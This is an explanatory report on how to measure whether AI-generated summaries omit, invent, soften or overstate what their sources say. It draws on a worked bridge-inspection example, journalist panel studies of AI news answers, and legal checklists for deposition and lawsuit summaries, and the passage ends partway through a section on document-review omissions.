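# Faithfulness of automated summaries: how to measure whether they soften or omit what the source says

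## What a summary can leave out or change

Automated summarisation uses a computer program to condense a text or recording (the source) into a shorter text. The source might be a news article, a meeting transcript or a patient's medical record. Most current summarisers are large language models (LLMs), programs that learn patterns from very large collections of text and generate new text in response to an instruction.

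A language model can also write the source. Many models write intermediate text, called a reasoning trace or chain of thought, before they answer. *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* (2026) points out that the researchers who popularised the term left open whether a network that writes such text is really reasoning. Some AI companies show users a shorter account of the trace, called a reasoning summary, instead of the trace itself.

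People usually read a summary instead of the source, so they can't easily notice what it omits or changes. An auditor who compares the two texts needs a separate name for each kind of fault, because a method that finds one may miss another.

### Four faults

Take an invented note from an engineer to a town council. It contains six claims, numbered here for reference.

> (1) An engineer inspected the Mill Lane footbridge on 4 March. (2) The deck is in good condition. (3) The main cables appear to be sound. (4) The engineer could not reach the anchorages at the ends of the cables. (5) Corrosion on one bearing is severe. (6) The council should close the bridge until it has replaced the bearing.

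An invention is a claim in a summary that has no basis in the source, such as "the bridge closed on 5 March". Researchers usually call this hallucination. Claims that contradict the source also count, so a summary that changes the inspection date to 4 May contains an invention. *FineSurE* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2024), a method for evaluating summaries, covers both cases in its definition of faithfulness: the summariser must not distort the information in the source or add anything that a reader could not infer directly from it.

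An omission is a claim that the source establishes but the summary leaves out. A summary that doesn't mention the anchorages omits claim 4, even if every word in it is true. *HAD* (2025), a classification of errors in model output, lists "baseless information" and "information omission" as separate errors. Fixing one can make the other worse. An editor who deletes every doubtful sentence will remove invented claims but may well create omissions.

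In the remaining two faults, the summary keeps the claim but changes it. Softening makes the claim less severe, critical or urgent than it was in the source. "One bearing has some corrosion" softens claim 5, and "the council may wish to consider a closure" softens claim 6.

Certainty inflation makes a claim more certain than it is in the source, usually by dropping a hedge (a word or phrase that marks doubt). "The main cables are sound" inflates claim 3, because the engineer wrote only that they appear to be. *Possible or Definite?* (Du, Lu and Qu, 2026) gives a medical example in which a model rewrites "possible pneumonia" as "pneumonia". A doctor who reads the rewritten version may start treatment instead of ordering another scan. The paper treats "likely", "possible" and "unclear" as different levels of certainty, so even a change from "possible" to "likely" is inflation.

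A summary can also make a claim sound more certain without dropping a word like "may". The checklist in *Cross-Lingual LLM-Judge Transfer via Evaluation Decomposition* (2026) includes a question about lost hedges, but it also has the checker look at attribution. If a source attributes a finding to one study and the summary presents it as general consensus, the reader loses a reason to doubt it. The same happens when the summary presents a hypothesis as an established fact.

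Published schemes classify a lost hedge differently. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) counts it as a hallucination, labelled "omission of qualifiers", because a tentative source does not support a definite claim. In *COVERAGE-TRACE*, Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026) count a missing qualification as an omission. Both positions are defensible, so one missing "appear to" can raise the hallucination count in one audit and the omission count in another. Counting certainty inflation separately avoids the problem.

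### Two scales of tone

Reviewers often complain that a summary has changed the tone of its source. Tone covers at least two properties: certainty (how firmly the writer commits to a claim) and severity (how grave, critical or urgent the matter is). A summary can strengthen a claim by dropping a hedge, which turns a possibility into a fact, or weaken it by dropping a word of severity.

In everyday use, "softening" a statement can mean making it either less severe or less certain. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) describes hedging language as words that soften a statement, such as "somewhat" and "possibly". A somewhat loose bolt is a definite but minor problem, while a possibly loose bolt may be no problem at all or a serious one. In this report, softening means understating severity only. A summary that drops the word "possibly" has a different fault, which is inflating certainty.

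Suppose the engineer had written "One bearing may have severe corrosion". A summariser could change that sentence in several ways.

| Wording in the summary | Certainty | Severity |
|---|---|---|
| One bearing has severe corrosion | Higher | Unchanged |
| One bearing may have slight corrosion | Unchanged | Lower |
| One bearing has slight corrosion | Higher | Lower |

A reviewer who marks tone on a single scale from mild to strong could give "One bearing has slight corrosion" the same mark as the original, because the added certainty offsets the reduced severity. Yet the council would act differently on the two sentences. It would need to look more closely at a possible serious defect, perhaps the same day, but could leave a definite slight one for routine maintenance.

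How alarming a summary sounds is not a reliable guide to its faithfulness, because dropping a hedge can exaggerate either bad news or good news. Changing "may have severe corrosion" to "has severe corrosion" makes a bridge seem more dangerous than the source suggests, while changing "the main cables appear to be sound" to "the main cables are sound" makes it seem safer.

A summariser can also err in the opposite direction on both scales, by exaggerating a small defect or adding a "may" to a firm finding. An added hedge doesn't change the severity of a finding, but it gives the reader an excuse to delay acting on it. An audit of whether summaries play things down should therefore record added hedges as well as lost ones.

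### Checking in two directions

A checker can begin from either text. Beginning from the summary, the checker takes each claim in it and looks for a basis in the source. The result is support:

Support = (claims in the summary that the source backs) ÷ (all claims in the summary)

Beginning from the source, the checker lists its claims and looks for each one in the summary. The result is coverage:

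Coverage = (listed source claims that appear in the summary) ÷ (all listed source claims)

Inventions lower only a summary's support, and omissions lower only its coverage. Song and colleagues call these measures faithfulness and completeness. In their example, only one sentence of a three-sentence summary is factually correct, so faithfulness is 33%, but the summary includes three of the source's four key facts, so completeness is 75%. Both figures are possible because a single error makes a whole sentence count as incorrect, even if the sentence also contains correct key facts.

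A summary can score 100% on either support or coverage and still fall short on the other. The summary "An engineer inspected the Mill Lane footbridge on 4 March" has support of 1/1, or 100%, but coverage of 1/6, or 17%. A complete copy of the engineer's note with two invented claims added has coverage of 100% but support of 6/8, or 75%. An exact copy scores 100% on both but saves the reader no time, so Song and colleagues add a third measure, conciseness, which is the share of the summary's sentences that relate to a key fact.

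Coverage takes more work to measure than support. To measure support, a checker goes through the claims in the summary, but an omitted fact, as Karkehabadi and colleagues put it, "leaves no output span to verify". Lin, Welch and colleagues (2026) explain in *OmitEHR* that, for a medical record, someone has to review the record, decide which facts in it are important, and only then look for those facts in the summary. The resulting list of separate claims, called a fact list, sets the denominator of coverage, so splitting the source into claims differently will give a different percentage for the same summary.

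Either a person or an LLM judge, a language model instructed to assess another model's output, can carry out either check. An LLM judge can pass a faulty summary or flag a sound one. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from an international network of government AI evaluators, recommends comparing automated scores with human judgements on a representative sample.

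### The engineer's note, worked through

Suppose a model reduces the engineer's note to this:

> An engineer inspected the Mill Lane footbridge on 4 March. The deck is in good condition and the main cables are sound.

The summary contains three claims, and the comparison with the note comes out as follows.

| Claim in the note | In the summary? | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Inspection on 4 March | Yes | None |
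| 2. Deck in good condition | Yes | None |
| 3. Main cables appear to be sound | Yes | Hedge lost |
| 4. Engineer could not reach the anchorages | No | Omission |
| 5. Severe corrosion on one bearing | No | Omission |
| 6. Council should close the bridge | No | Omission |

All three claims in the summary correspond to something in the note, so support is 100%. Three of the note's six claims appear in the summary, so coverage is 50%. The summary also dropped a hedge, which neither score reflects.

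The 100% depends on counting a claim as supported if the source makes the same claim at any level of certainty. Under a stricter rule, "the main cables are sound" has no support because the engineer was less certain, and support drops to 2/3, or 67%. If the checker counts sentences instead of claims, as Song and colleagues do, the whole second sentence fails under the stricter rule and support is 1/2, or 50%. Coverage also depends on the rule, and a checker who accepts only claims with their original certainty will find two of the six, or 33%. Because all these figures describe the same two sentences, readers cannot interpret a support score unless the auditor also publishes the rule. The simplest remedy is to apply the lenient rule to support and coverage and to report changes of certainty and severity in separate columns.

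Now compare another possible summary of the same note:

> The engineer could not reach the anchorages at the ends of the cables. One bearing is severely corroded. The council should close the bridge until it has replaced the bearing.

This summary again has 100% support and 50% coverage, but it would be far more useful to someone deciding whether to keep the bridge open. The scores are the same because the fractions give the date of the inspection the same weight as the recommendation to close.

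### Material and acceptable omissions

Every summary leaves something out, so low coverage does not prove that a summary is bad. *Focus On Facts* (2026), which presents a method for comparing the factual content of texts, warns that its model may penalise a faithful summary for keeping only some of the facts, because its training rewarded near-complete retention.

An audit needs a way to separate the omissions that matter from those any competent summariser would make. Accountants have long had a test for this. Under IFRS, the international accounting standards, information is material if omitting, misstating or obscuring it could reasonably influence the decisions that the main users of a company's financial reports base on them. The test applies to summaries with little change. An omission is material if it could change what a reader concludes or does, and acceptable otherwise. A guide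 for human raters in *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) makes a similar distinction. It allows a middling score for a summary that covers the most important points but lacks several secondary details, and reserves the top score for one that omits nothing "that would change the reader's understanding".

Under the accounting test, a claim is material only in relation to a particular reader and use. The IASB, the board that writes the accounting standards, kept this test when it drafted a definition for management commentary, a narrative that companies publish alongside their accounts. But it restated the test for decisions that investors and creditors make from the commentary and the related financial statements. The engineer's note shows why the restatement is necessary. Claims 4, 5 and 6 are material to a council officer who must decide whether people can cross the bridge, but only claim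 1 is material to a contracts clerk who must confirm that the inspection took place on time.

Once an auditor has fixed the reader and the use, they can compute coverage over the material claims alone. For the council officer, the summary about the deck and the cables scores 0/3 and the summary about the bearing scores 3/3, although each covers 50% of all claims. For the clerk, the first summary scores 1/1 and the second scores 0/1, so the ranking reverses. According to the NAAIMES guidance, the purpose of an evaluation shapes every decision after it. In an audit of omissions, one of those decisions is which claims to include in the denominator.

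There is some disagreement about how to decide whether a claim is material. Under the accounting test, a claim is material if it could alter a decision. Lin and colleagues instead define the importance of a sentence in a medical record as the probability that a clinician would include its content in a summary. Their definition has a practical advantage, since clinicians' past summaries provide plenty of evidence for estimating that probability. But the two standards can give different results, because clinicians may habitually include details that seldom affect treatment and may have no habit of including a rare finding that would. The accounting test is safer when the concern is that a summary hides something grave and unusual, though it requires more judgement.

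Whether an omission misleads can also depend on what the summary contains. In *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L. P.* (2024), a case about corporate disclosure to investors, the U.S. Supreme Court distinguished pure omissions from half-truths. A pure omission is silence that the circumstances give no special significance, while a half-truth is an accurate statement that lacks a critical qualification. The law firm Patterson Belknap, in *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab*, quotes the Court's example of a child who has eaten a whole cake. Keeping quiet about it is a pure omission, and telling his parents that he had dessert is a half-truth. The Court held that the securities rule at issue covers half-truths but not pure omissions.

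A summary that says "The main cables are sound" without mentioning the anchorages is close to a half-truth, even after an editor restores "appear to be". It includes the engineer's favourable view of the cables but leaves out the limit on what the engineer could inspect. If the summary didn't mention the cables at all, leaving out the anchorages would still be an omission, but it wouldn't leave a reassuring statement unqualified. The fact list should therefore mark claims that limit other claims, so that a checker who finds the main claim in a summary knows to look for its qualification.

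The legal line is too lenient for summaries in one respect, because a material omission can mislead even when no particular sentence in the summary depends on the missing claim. Readers take a summary as an account of the whole source, so if it contains no warning, they will treat that as a sign that the source contained none.

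## How journalists rate AI answers about the news

In a panel rating, people who know the subject read a whole AI answer and grade it against set criteria, so an auditor doesn't need to list the source's claims first. The BBC published a study using this method in February 2025 and a larger one that October with the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters. Both studies tested AI assistants, products such as ChatGPT that answer users' questions, often after searching the web.

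The BBC normally blocks AI chatbots from its website, but in December 2024 it gave access to OpenAI's ChatGPT, Microsoft's Copilot, Google's Gemini and Perplexity. *AI assistants error prone when it comes to news* (Price, 2025) reports that the BBC asked them 100 questions about the news and that its journalists rated the answers on seven criteria, including accuracy, attribution and impartiality. The journalists found a significant issue in 51% of answers and some issue in 91%. According to BBC News' *AI chatbots unable to accurately summarise news, BBC finds*, 19% of the answers that cited BBC content introduced factual errors, such as a wrong number or date.

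### How the larger study worked

*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (EBU and BBC, 2025) explains how the organisers chose their questions. They started with a longlist of news questions that people had typed into search engines and kept the 30 on which the most broadcasters had published something an assistant could use. They didn't consider difficulty or try to trap the assistants. The questions included "Who is the Pope?" and "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?"

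Twenty-two broadcasters from 18 countries took part, working in 14 languages. Between 24 May and 10 June 2025 they put the questions to the free versions of the same four assistants, starting a new chat each time. Broadcasters that normally block AI assistants lifted their blocks for the test. Each prompt began with a request to use the broadcaster's own sources where possible.

The Finnish broadcaster Yle ran the test in both Finnish and Swedish, so a full set would have contained 23 × 30 × 4 = 2,760 answers. Refusals, failed attempts and absent raters reduced this to 2,709. Some broadcasters also asked their own questions, which added 353 answers and brought the total to 3,062. Most of the published percentages cover only the 2,709.

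The raters were 271 journalists from the participating broadcasters. They checked the answers against their own expertise and professional sources without knowing which assistant had written them, according to DW's *AI chatbots fail at accurate news, major study reveals* (2025), an article by one of the participants. They applied five criteria:

- accuracy, including the accuracy of direct quotes
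- sourcing, meaning whether the cited sources support the claims
- whether the answer distinguishes opinion from fact
- editorialising, meaning that the assistant adds a judgement that is not in the cited source
- context, meaning enough information and perspectives for a non-expert to understand the answer.

For each criterion, a journalist could choose "no issues", "some issues", "significant issues" or "don't know". An inaccuracy was significant if it "could materially mislead the reader". This resembles the accountants' test of materiality, except that the journalists considered a general reader rather than someone making a particular decision. On the other criteria, an issue was significant if it materially affected that aspect of the answer.

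### What the 45% includes

The journalists found at least one significant issue in 45% of answers, and at least one issue of any size in 81%. The results varied widely between broadcasters.

| Criterion | Answers with a significant issue | Lowest and highest broadcaster |
|---|---|---|
| Any of the five | 45% | 26% and 67% |
| Sourcing | 31% | 14% and 51% |
| Accuracy | 20% | 8% and 40% |
| Context | 14% | 4% and 24% |
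| Opinion presented as fact | 6% | 1% and 17% |
| Editorialising | 6% | 2% and 15% |

The editorialising figure has a smaller base, the 2,221 answers that used or referred to the broadcaster's own content.

Sourcing faults contribute most to the total, but they don't necessarily involve distortion. An answer without a link to a specific page counted as having a significant sourcing issue, even if everything in it was true. This applied to 42% of Gemini's answers, which helps to explain why 76% of them had a significant issue of some kind, compared with 30% to 37% for the other assistants. Gemini often credited a broadcaster without linking to it, which the EBU and BBC suggest may have been a response to the prompt's request to use that broadcaster's sources.

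The headline of the EBU's press release, *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025), nevertheless gave 45% as the rate of misrepresentation. In the report, 15% of the answers that referred to a participating broadcaster's content reproduced it with a significant inaccuracy, and this figure is a better measure of misrepresentation.

The overall rate of significant issues for the same assistants also depends on which questions the panel chooses. Excluding sourcing issues, 48% of answers to "Is Trump starting a trade war?" had a significant issue, compared with 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup.

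### Missing context and changed tone

The context rating comes closest to measuring omission. Journalists found a significant issue with context in 376 of the 2,709 answers, or 14%. They marked another 839 as having some issue, so 45% had a context problem of some kind (the match with the headline figure is a coincidence). Copilot had the highest rate of significant context issues, at 23%, while the others ranged from 10% to 13%. The Swedish broadcaster SVT thought this was probably because Copilot gave the shortest answers.

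The EBU and BBC's *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025), published alongside the results, classifies the faults found in AI answers. It has separate classes for omitting a material detail and omitting a material viewpoint. In one example of a missing detail, the Belgian broadcaster VRT asked ChatGPT whether climate change was getting better. ChatGPT replied that climate change had intensified 25 of the 219 extreme weather events analysed in 2024, which is 11%. According to the cited source, only 29 of the 219 events had enough data for a detailed study, and climate change had intensified 25 of those 29, or 86%. The figures 25 and 219 are both in the source, but omitting the 29 softened the finding, because a reader would conclude that climate change seldom made the weather worse.

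Presenting opinion as fact inflates certainty. A Copilot answer to Radio-Canada stated that US tariffs were equivalent to those of the country's trading partners. Radio-Canada's journalist pointed out that this was the White House's explanation and that several economists had refuted it.

The toolkit also has a class for over-confident tone, for answers that sound more certain than the available facts warrant. In its example, from the Spanish broadcaster RTVE, an assistant was asked whether Trump was starting a trade war and answered that he had already escalated one. (The toolkit attributes this answer to Perplexity, but the main report attributes it to ChatGPT.) The organisers cite OpenAI research suggesting that models sound over-confident because training and testing reward guessing rather than admitting uncertainty.

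None of the rating questions covered over-confidence, so how often it occurred is unknown. The journalists recorded some cases in the context category. For example, after the 2025 earthquake in Myanmar, the US Geological Survey's model gave a 35% probability of between 10,000 and 100,000 deaths. Gemini reported only that the agency had estimated the toll could exceed 10,000. The answer kept the hedge "could" but left out the probability, which readers needed to judge how likely such a toll was.

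The report has no separate category for softening. In an answer about a strike in Birmingham, Perplexity changed a union leader's "savage pay cuts" to "drastic pay reductions", which is arguably milder, and the report lists this as an altered quote. Editorialising can make an answer harsher as well as milder. ChatGPT, citing the Belgian broadcaster RTBF, described Trump's methods for setting tariffs as "simplistic, even flawed", although RTBF had used neither word. The 6% for editorialising therefore doesn't measure how often assistants played something down. To measure that, an auditor has to compare the answer's wording with the source's, as researchers do when they study framing in news summaries.

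### One mark for a whole answer

A panel rating shows whether an answer has a serious gap, but not how many claims are missing. Suppose a journalist rated summaries of the engineer's note about the Mill Lane footbridge. A summary that left out only the recommendation to close the bridge would have a significant issue with context, and so would one that also left out the corrosion and the unreachable anchorages. If a new version of the summariser restored two of those three claims, its rating might not change. Clinical auditors who score a whole note on a scale face a similar problem.

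The length of an answer also affects its rating, because a longer answer has more room for context but makes more statements that could be wrong. Copilot and ChatGPT had almost the same overall rate of significant issues (37% and 36%), but Copilot did worse on context and ChatGPT on sourcing.

The assistants were also answering questions, which is a different task from condensing a supplied text. BBC News blurred this difference when it wrote that the BBC had asked the chatbots to summarise 100 stories. The BBC itself said, in a description Owen (2025) quotes, that it asked the assistants questions about the news and prompted them to use BBC articles where possible.

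An assistant that answers a question first has to find a source, and it may choose the wrong one. Copilot told the BBC that a bird flu vaccine trial was under way in Oxford, based on a BBC article from 2006. The journalists were right to mark this as a serious error, but the statement may have been faithful to the article, so the error does not show how well Copilot summarizes a text.

Journalists can also fault an answer for omitting something its sources don't contain, because the question about context concerned what a reader needs. Gemini used two Kremlin pages and one from a Russian embassy to answer a question about how long Putin had been president. RTBF's journalist objected that the answer didn't mention the constitutional changes that had allowed him to stay in office. Those pages don't mention them either, so a complete summary of all three would have had the same gap. For these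 reasons, the 14% doesn't measure how often summaries leave out what their sources say.

### Raters with a stake in the result

The journalists worked for organisations whose content the assistants were using, often without permission. CBC/Radio-Canada was among several Canadian media organisations suing OpenAI over copyright at the time. In a BBC survey of UK adults, 42% said they would trust a news source less if an AI summary of its content contained errors. The report that presents the ratings also calls on regulators to act.

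None of this shows that the journalists rated unfairly. Hiding the assistants' names made it harder to favour one over another, but it couldn't stop journalists from being too strict with all four. Peter Archer, who runs the BBC's generative AI programme, told Borchardt (2025) that the BBC had expected some inaccuracy in the first study, though perhaps not as much as it found.

Each broadcaster's project team reviewed every significant issue that journalists had flagged, to confirm that the evidence was clear and the classification correct, and a central team then checked them again. This should have removed many false alarms. The organisers do not describe a similar search for serious faults in answers that a journalist had passed, and omissions are easy to miss.

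The report gives no figure for agreement between journalists, so it is unclear how far two of them would have agreed on the same answer. It refers to the "original evaluator" of an answer, which suggests that only one journalist rated each. The rate of significant issues ranged from 26% to 67% across broadcasters. The EBU and BBC accept that real differences between languages and differences in how strictly journalists rated may both have contributed to this gap, and they warn against ranking countries on these figures.

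The ratings would have been easier to interpret if journalists from different broadcasters had rated some of the same answers, so that the organisers could measure agreement. The organisers could also have mixed in unlabelled answers written by human journalists to estimate the panel's false-alarm rate, the share of sound answers that it wrongly flags. They note that all media organisations occasionally make these kinds of errors.

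The individual examples are stronger evidence than the percentages. Most of them identify the assistant, the question and the discrepancy, so a reader can judge the fault without trusting the rating scale.

### The companies' replies and the change between rounds

BBC News printed two statements from OpenAI responding to the February study. OpenAI said in the first that it helped 300 million weekly users find quality content through summaries, quotes and links, and in the second that it had worked with partners to make citations more accurate and would keep improving its search results. It did not dispute the BBC's findings or address missing context in either statement. BBC News had also approached the other three companies for comment. In October, DW repeated OpenAI's first statement from February.

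The results improved between the two rounds. Among the answers the BBC rated, the share with a significant issue fell from 51% to 37%. Significant issues with context fell from 22% to 13%, and problems in telling opinion from fact fell from 12% to 3%. But the comparison is rough, because the BBC rated 362 answers in the first round and 237 in the second, and it used paid versions of some assistants only in the first. The organisers also had to choose the second set of questions further in advance, so it probably covered fewer fast-moving stories, which assistants handle badly. Gemini's rate of significant context issues fell from 36% to 5%, but the second round had only roughly 60 answers per assistant, so 5% is about three answers.

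All these rates describe products from 2024 and 2025. OpenAI had replaced GPT-4o, the model behind the ChatGPT answers, by the time the October report came out. The EBU said then that it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis, but it and the BBC do not appear to have published another round. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026), a report on an event in July 2026, still gives the October 2025 figures.

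A newer test used an AI model instead of a panel to grade the answers. The start-up Forum AI built the model with advice from experts, put more than 3,100 news questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Anthropic's Claude and xAI's Grok, and published the results in May 2026. The Straits Times' *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* reports that nearly 36% of the answers about elections contained a factual error, while 90% failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources. The 90% figure, like the EBU's 45%, depends heavily on which kinds of failure the testers combined. Anthropic said it would welcome the chance to review the underlying data, and the other three companies did not comment.

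### Tests on supplied texts

Some news organisations have built AI tools that draw only on their own or their partners' articles instead of searching the open web. ChatEurope, a joint project of European media companies, runs a chatbot that answers only from its partners' articles. ChatEurope (2026) reports that the team began with the fastest language model available but found that its answers lacked details from the articles. It then switched to a slower, more capable model, whose answers it judged to be much better. *New York Times tests out AI-generated search summaries* (Tani, 2026) reports that the newspaper began testing AI summaries of its own reporting on a small group of readers in 2026. The Next Web's *The New York Times is testing AI summaries on readers* points out that such a summary can still misstate an accurate article.

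In one newsroom test, journalists gave several models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, transcripts and minutes of local government meetings, and the summaries were compared with those texts. According to Futurism's *No AI Was Used in the Making of This Article*, the short summaries contained almost no invented statements. Summaries of about 500 words did worse than the human benchmark and left out roughly half the facts. Columbia Journalism Review's *I Tested How Well AI Tools Work for Journalism* therefore advises reporters to use long AI summaries only for background research and never to publish them.

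"Half the facts" is a coverage figure, which the broadcasters' panels could not produce. All coverage figures depend on the testers' list of facts, and a standard list would be hard to write. Columbia Journalism Review describes a workshop at which 23 journalists discussed a shared benchmark for newsroom tasks, including summarisation, and found that it would be difficult because editorial contexts varied so much.

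## How lawyers check a summary against a list of facts

Before a civil trial, each side can require the other to hand over relevant documents and answer questions, a stage called discovery. It often includes depositions, in which a lawyer questions a witness under oath and a reporter takes down every word. A single transcript can run to hundreds of pages (Farzi, Dietz and Lewis, 2026, *Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions*), and lawyers have to extract the important facts under tight deadlines. Some now start from a summary written by a language model.

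Depositions are harder to summarise than news articles, which usually put the main point first and then return to it. In *Aspect Classification for Legal Depositions* (2020), Chakravarty, Chekuri and colleagues explain that the important parts of a deposition often come in the middle or near the end. When a witness makes a key admission, the questioning lawyer may move on to keep the witness from elaborating, so the admission may appear only once. Many answers also make no sense without the question before them or an earlier one. When the researchers tried a summariser trained on news articles, it left out important information.

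Suppose someone injured on the Mill Lane footbridge sues the council, and the engineer who inspected the bridge says in a deposition that the cables looked sound but the anchorages were out of reach. If the council's lawyers read a summary that leaves out the anchorages, they may build a defence on the cables looking sound. The other side can then read out the omitted part at trial.

### From transcript to fact list

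Farzi and colleagues built a prototype that checks a deposition summary in three steps.

1. A language model extracts the key facts from the transcript and writes each as a sentence that makes sense on its own. It records the page and line where the supporting testimony starts and ends.
2. A model looks for each fact in the summary and scores it 2 if it is fully present, 1 if it is partially present and 0 if it is missing. It also explains which part of a partially present fact is absent.
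3. The model checks the summary's own citations to the transcript for accuracy, coverage and sufficiency. In the paper's example, a summary values a life insurance policy at $10 million, but the cited testimony gives only the amount and doesn't mention life insurance. The prototype rates that citation accurate and covered, but insufficient.

Here is an invented summary of the engineer's deposition, with page and line numbers in brackets:

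> On 4 March the engineer saw no damage to the cables (112:4–9). The engineer later told the council that a bearing was corroded (131:15–22).

The fact list and scores might look like this.

| Testimony | Fact | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 112:4–7 | The engineer saw no damage to the cables on 4 March | 2 |
| 112:8–9 | The engineer could not reach the anchorages | 0 |
| 131:15–18 | The engineer phoned the council on 5 March to report severe corrosion on a bearing | 1 |
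| 131:19–22 | The engineer is unsure whether the council had already decided to keep the bridge open | 0 |

An auditor who wants a coverage figure has to decide how much a partial match counts. Coverage is 25% if only full matches count, 38% (3/8) if partial matches count as half, and 50% if they count in full. The score of 1 also doesn't show what went wrong. The summary left out the date of the call, which may not matter, and softened "severe corrosion" to "corroded", which probably does. An auditor should keep the explanation with the score.

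Both citations in the example point to the right testimony, and the first even includes the lines about the anchorages. A citation check can expose an unsupported statement, but a lawyer needs the fact list to see that the summary left out the rest of the passage.

Farzi and colleagues demonstrated this method on nine public transcripts from civil cases, averaging about 3,760 lines each. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the summaries, and a smaller model, Claude 3 Haiku, checked them. The paper shows how a lawyer could use the results to choose between two summaries or improve one, but it does not report measuring Haiku's accuracy or testing the method with lawyers. Nextpoint, the litigation-software company where Lewis works, supported the research with a gift.

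The method also depends heavily on the first step, in which a model extracts the facts. If the model leaves the anchorages off the list, a summary that omits them will look complete. The model could also drop a hedge when it combines a question and an answer into one sentence, turning "I think so" into a plain statement of fact. A summary that repeated the overstatement would then score 2. Before scoring any summaries, an auditor should compare part of the list with the transcript. Researchers plant omissions in summaries to test separately whether a model notices that a listed fact is missing.

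### A fixed checklist for long case files

An auditor can also write the list before seeing the source. *EXPERTLONGBENCH* (Ruan, Nair and colleagues, 2025) uses a 26-item checklist for summaries of lawsuits. The researchers worked on the checklist with legal experts, and it took more than ten hours to create. Its items include the filing date, the parties, the legal basis of the claim and the remedy sought. For each item, one model extracts the relevant information from the AI summary and another compares it with the information in an expert's summary of the same case.

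Recall is the share of information in the expert's summary that the AI summary also contains, and precision is the share of information in the AI summary that the expert's also contains. The F1 score combines them as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), which is closer to the lower of the two. The best of 11 models scored only 16.5 out of 100 on summaries of lawsuits. The best score was 7.9 for writing a statement of facts from transcripts, a task closer to summarising depositions.

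The benchmark's tasks also cover fields such as medicine and finance. Across all of them, models produced something for more than 67% of the checklist items, but much of it was wrong. A checker who ticks "remedy sought" just because the summary mentions remedies will therefore overstate coverage.

*GAVEL* (Dou, Mamut and Xu, 2026) uses the same 26 items but gives partial credit. It found that 76% of checklist items contain several values, such as the names of several parties. Under an all-or-nothing rule, a summary that names four of five parties gets no credit for recall on that item. *GAVEL* matches the values one by one. For items with a single value, it gives half credit if one version contains the other. Partial credit probably explains some of the gap between its scores and ExpertLongBench's, although the two studies also used different models and cases.

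Gavel's test set contains 100 American lawsuits, 83 of them filed in 2025. The case files range from about 32,000 to 512,000 tokens (words or parts of words). For comparison, the researchers used summaries from the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, a public website whose legal experts spend one to four hours on each summary.

In the Gavel study, 78% of the experts' summaries included facts that didn't fit any checklist item, with an average of 6.8 such facts. One example is that a case has closed. To score these "residual" facts, Gavel takes the text that the checklist doesn't cover, splits it into separate facts and compares those in the AI summary with those in the expert's. The table gives F1 scores, out of 100, for checklist facts and residual facts.

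| Model | Checklist | Facts outside the checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 59.1 | 7.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 56.9 | 9.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 56.3 | 8.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 55.3 | 10.5 |
| GPT-5 | 54.7 | 16.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 53.8 | 17.3 |
| GPT-oss 20B | 52.8 | 5.0 |
| Qwen3 32B | 51.8 | 6.3 |
| Qwen3 14B | 50.4 | 4.8 |
| Qwen3 30B-A3B | 49.0 | 1.8 |
| Gemma3 12B | 46.4 | 6.0 |
| Gemma3 27B | 45.8 | 3.5 |

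All twelve models date from 2025, so the pattern of their errors is more useful than their scores, which are weak evidence about the best models available now. For ten of the twelve, precision was at least 10 points higher than recall. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, had a precision of 66.6 and a recall of 55.3. Dou and colleagues conclude that the models omitted information more often than they invented it.

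Gavel compares the AI summary with an expert's summary, not with the case file, so a true fact that the expert left out lowers precision just as an invention does. A precision of 66.6 therefore does not mean that a third of the summary was invented. Recall has a similar limitation, because if the expert overlooked something important, the AI summary can omit it without penalty.

The omissions were concentrated in rare items. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.97 out of 1 for reporting the filing date, but 0.12, 0.11 and 0 on the three items about settlements. The settlement scores are based on few cases, since only 8 of the 100 had settlement terms to report. Settlements also tend to appear near the end of a file, while the parties' names recur throughout.

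Some omissions may result from brevity. For the longest cases, the experts wrote about 1,200 words, while most of the commercial models wrote 500 to 800. However, models could often find the missing information. When they went through the files in sections and filled in the checklist as they read, recall was on average 28 points higher than in the summaries of the five best commercial models. This method also carried early mistakes forward, which led to more wrong values.

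Dou and colleagues also tested the checkers, using 160 hours of human annotation. The best of five models was right 74% of the time when deciding whether two versions of a single-value item matched. The researchers also tested how well models could extract the checklist, scoring them against items that people had extracted from the experts' summaries. GPT-5 had the best score for extraction from those same summaries, 72.2, while GPT-4.1 had the best score for extraction from the case files, 46.9. Part of that gap may come from the difference between the models, or from true facts in the case files that the experts had left out. The lower score is still a concern for the deposition method, which has to draw its list directly from the source.

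### What each kind of list misses

A fixed checklist reminds the checker to ask about things that are easy to forget. If settlement terms are on the list, a summary that omits them loses credit, even if the terms take up only two lines of a very long file. Because the questions are the same for every case, an auditor can compare summarisers and see which items they tend to miss. But a fixed checklist can't include an item for an admission that nobody expected, which may be the most important fact in a deposition.

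A list drawn from the source can include an unexpected admission, but it will also include the witness's education and home town, which often come up in the opening questions and are mostly ignored by lawyers later. Unless someone marks the important facts, a summary can score well by covering the trivial ones. Farzi and colleagues plan to let users mark facts as vital, but the prototype doesn't yet do this. Scores are also hard to compare between depositions, because each has a different list.

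Gavel combines the two approaches but gives little weight to facts outside the checklist. It weights them by the share of the expert's summary they take up, which is about 11% on average. Content makes up 90% of the overall score and writing style the other 10%, so a summary that missed every fact outside the checklist would lose only about 10 points out of 100, however important those facts were.

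For a deposition, an auditor could start with a short, fixed list of questions that apply to any witness in that kind of case, then add facts from the transcript. A lawyer who knows the dispute should mark which facts are material before anyone reads the summary. Otherwise, a fact may seem unimportant just because the summary left it out.

### Estimating what a document review missed

Lawyers have more experience measuring omissions in document searches, another part of discovery. A company that receives a request for documents may have to search a million emails for the relevant ones. It can't afford to have lawyers read every email the search discards, so it has to estimate how many of those are relevant.

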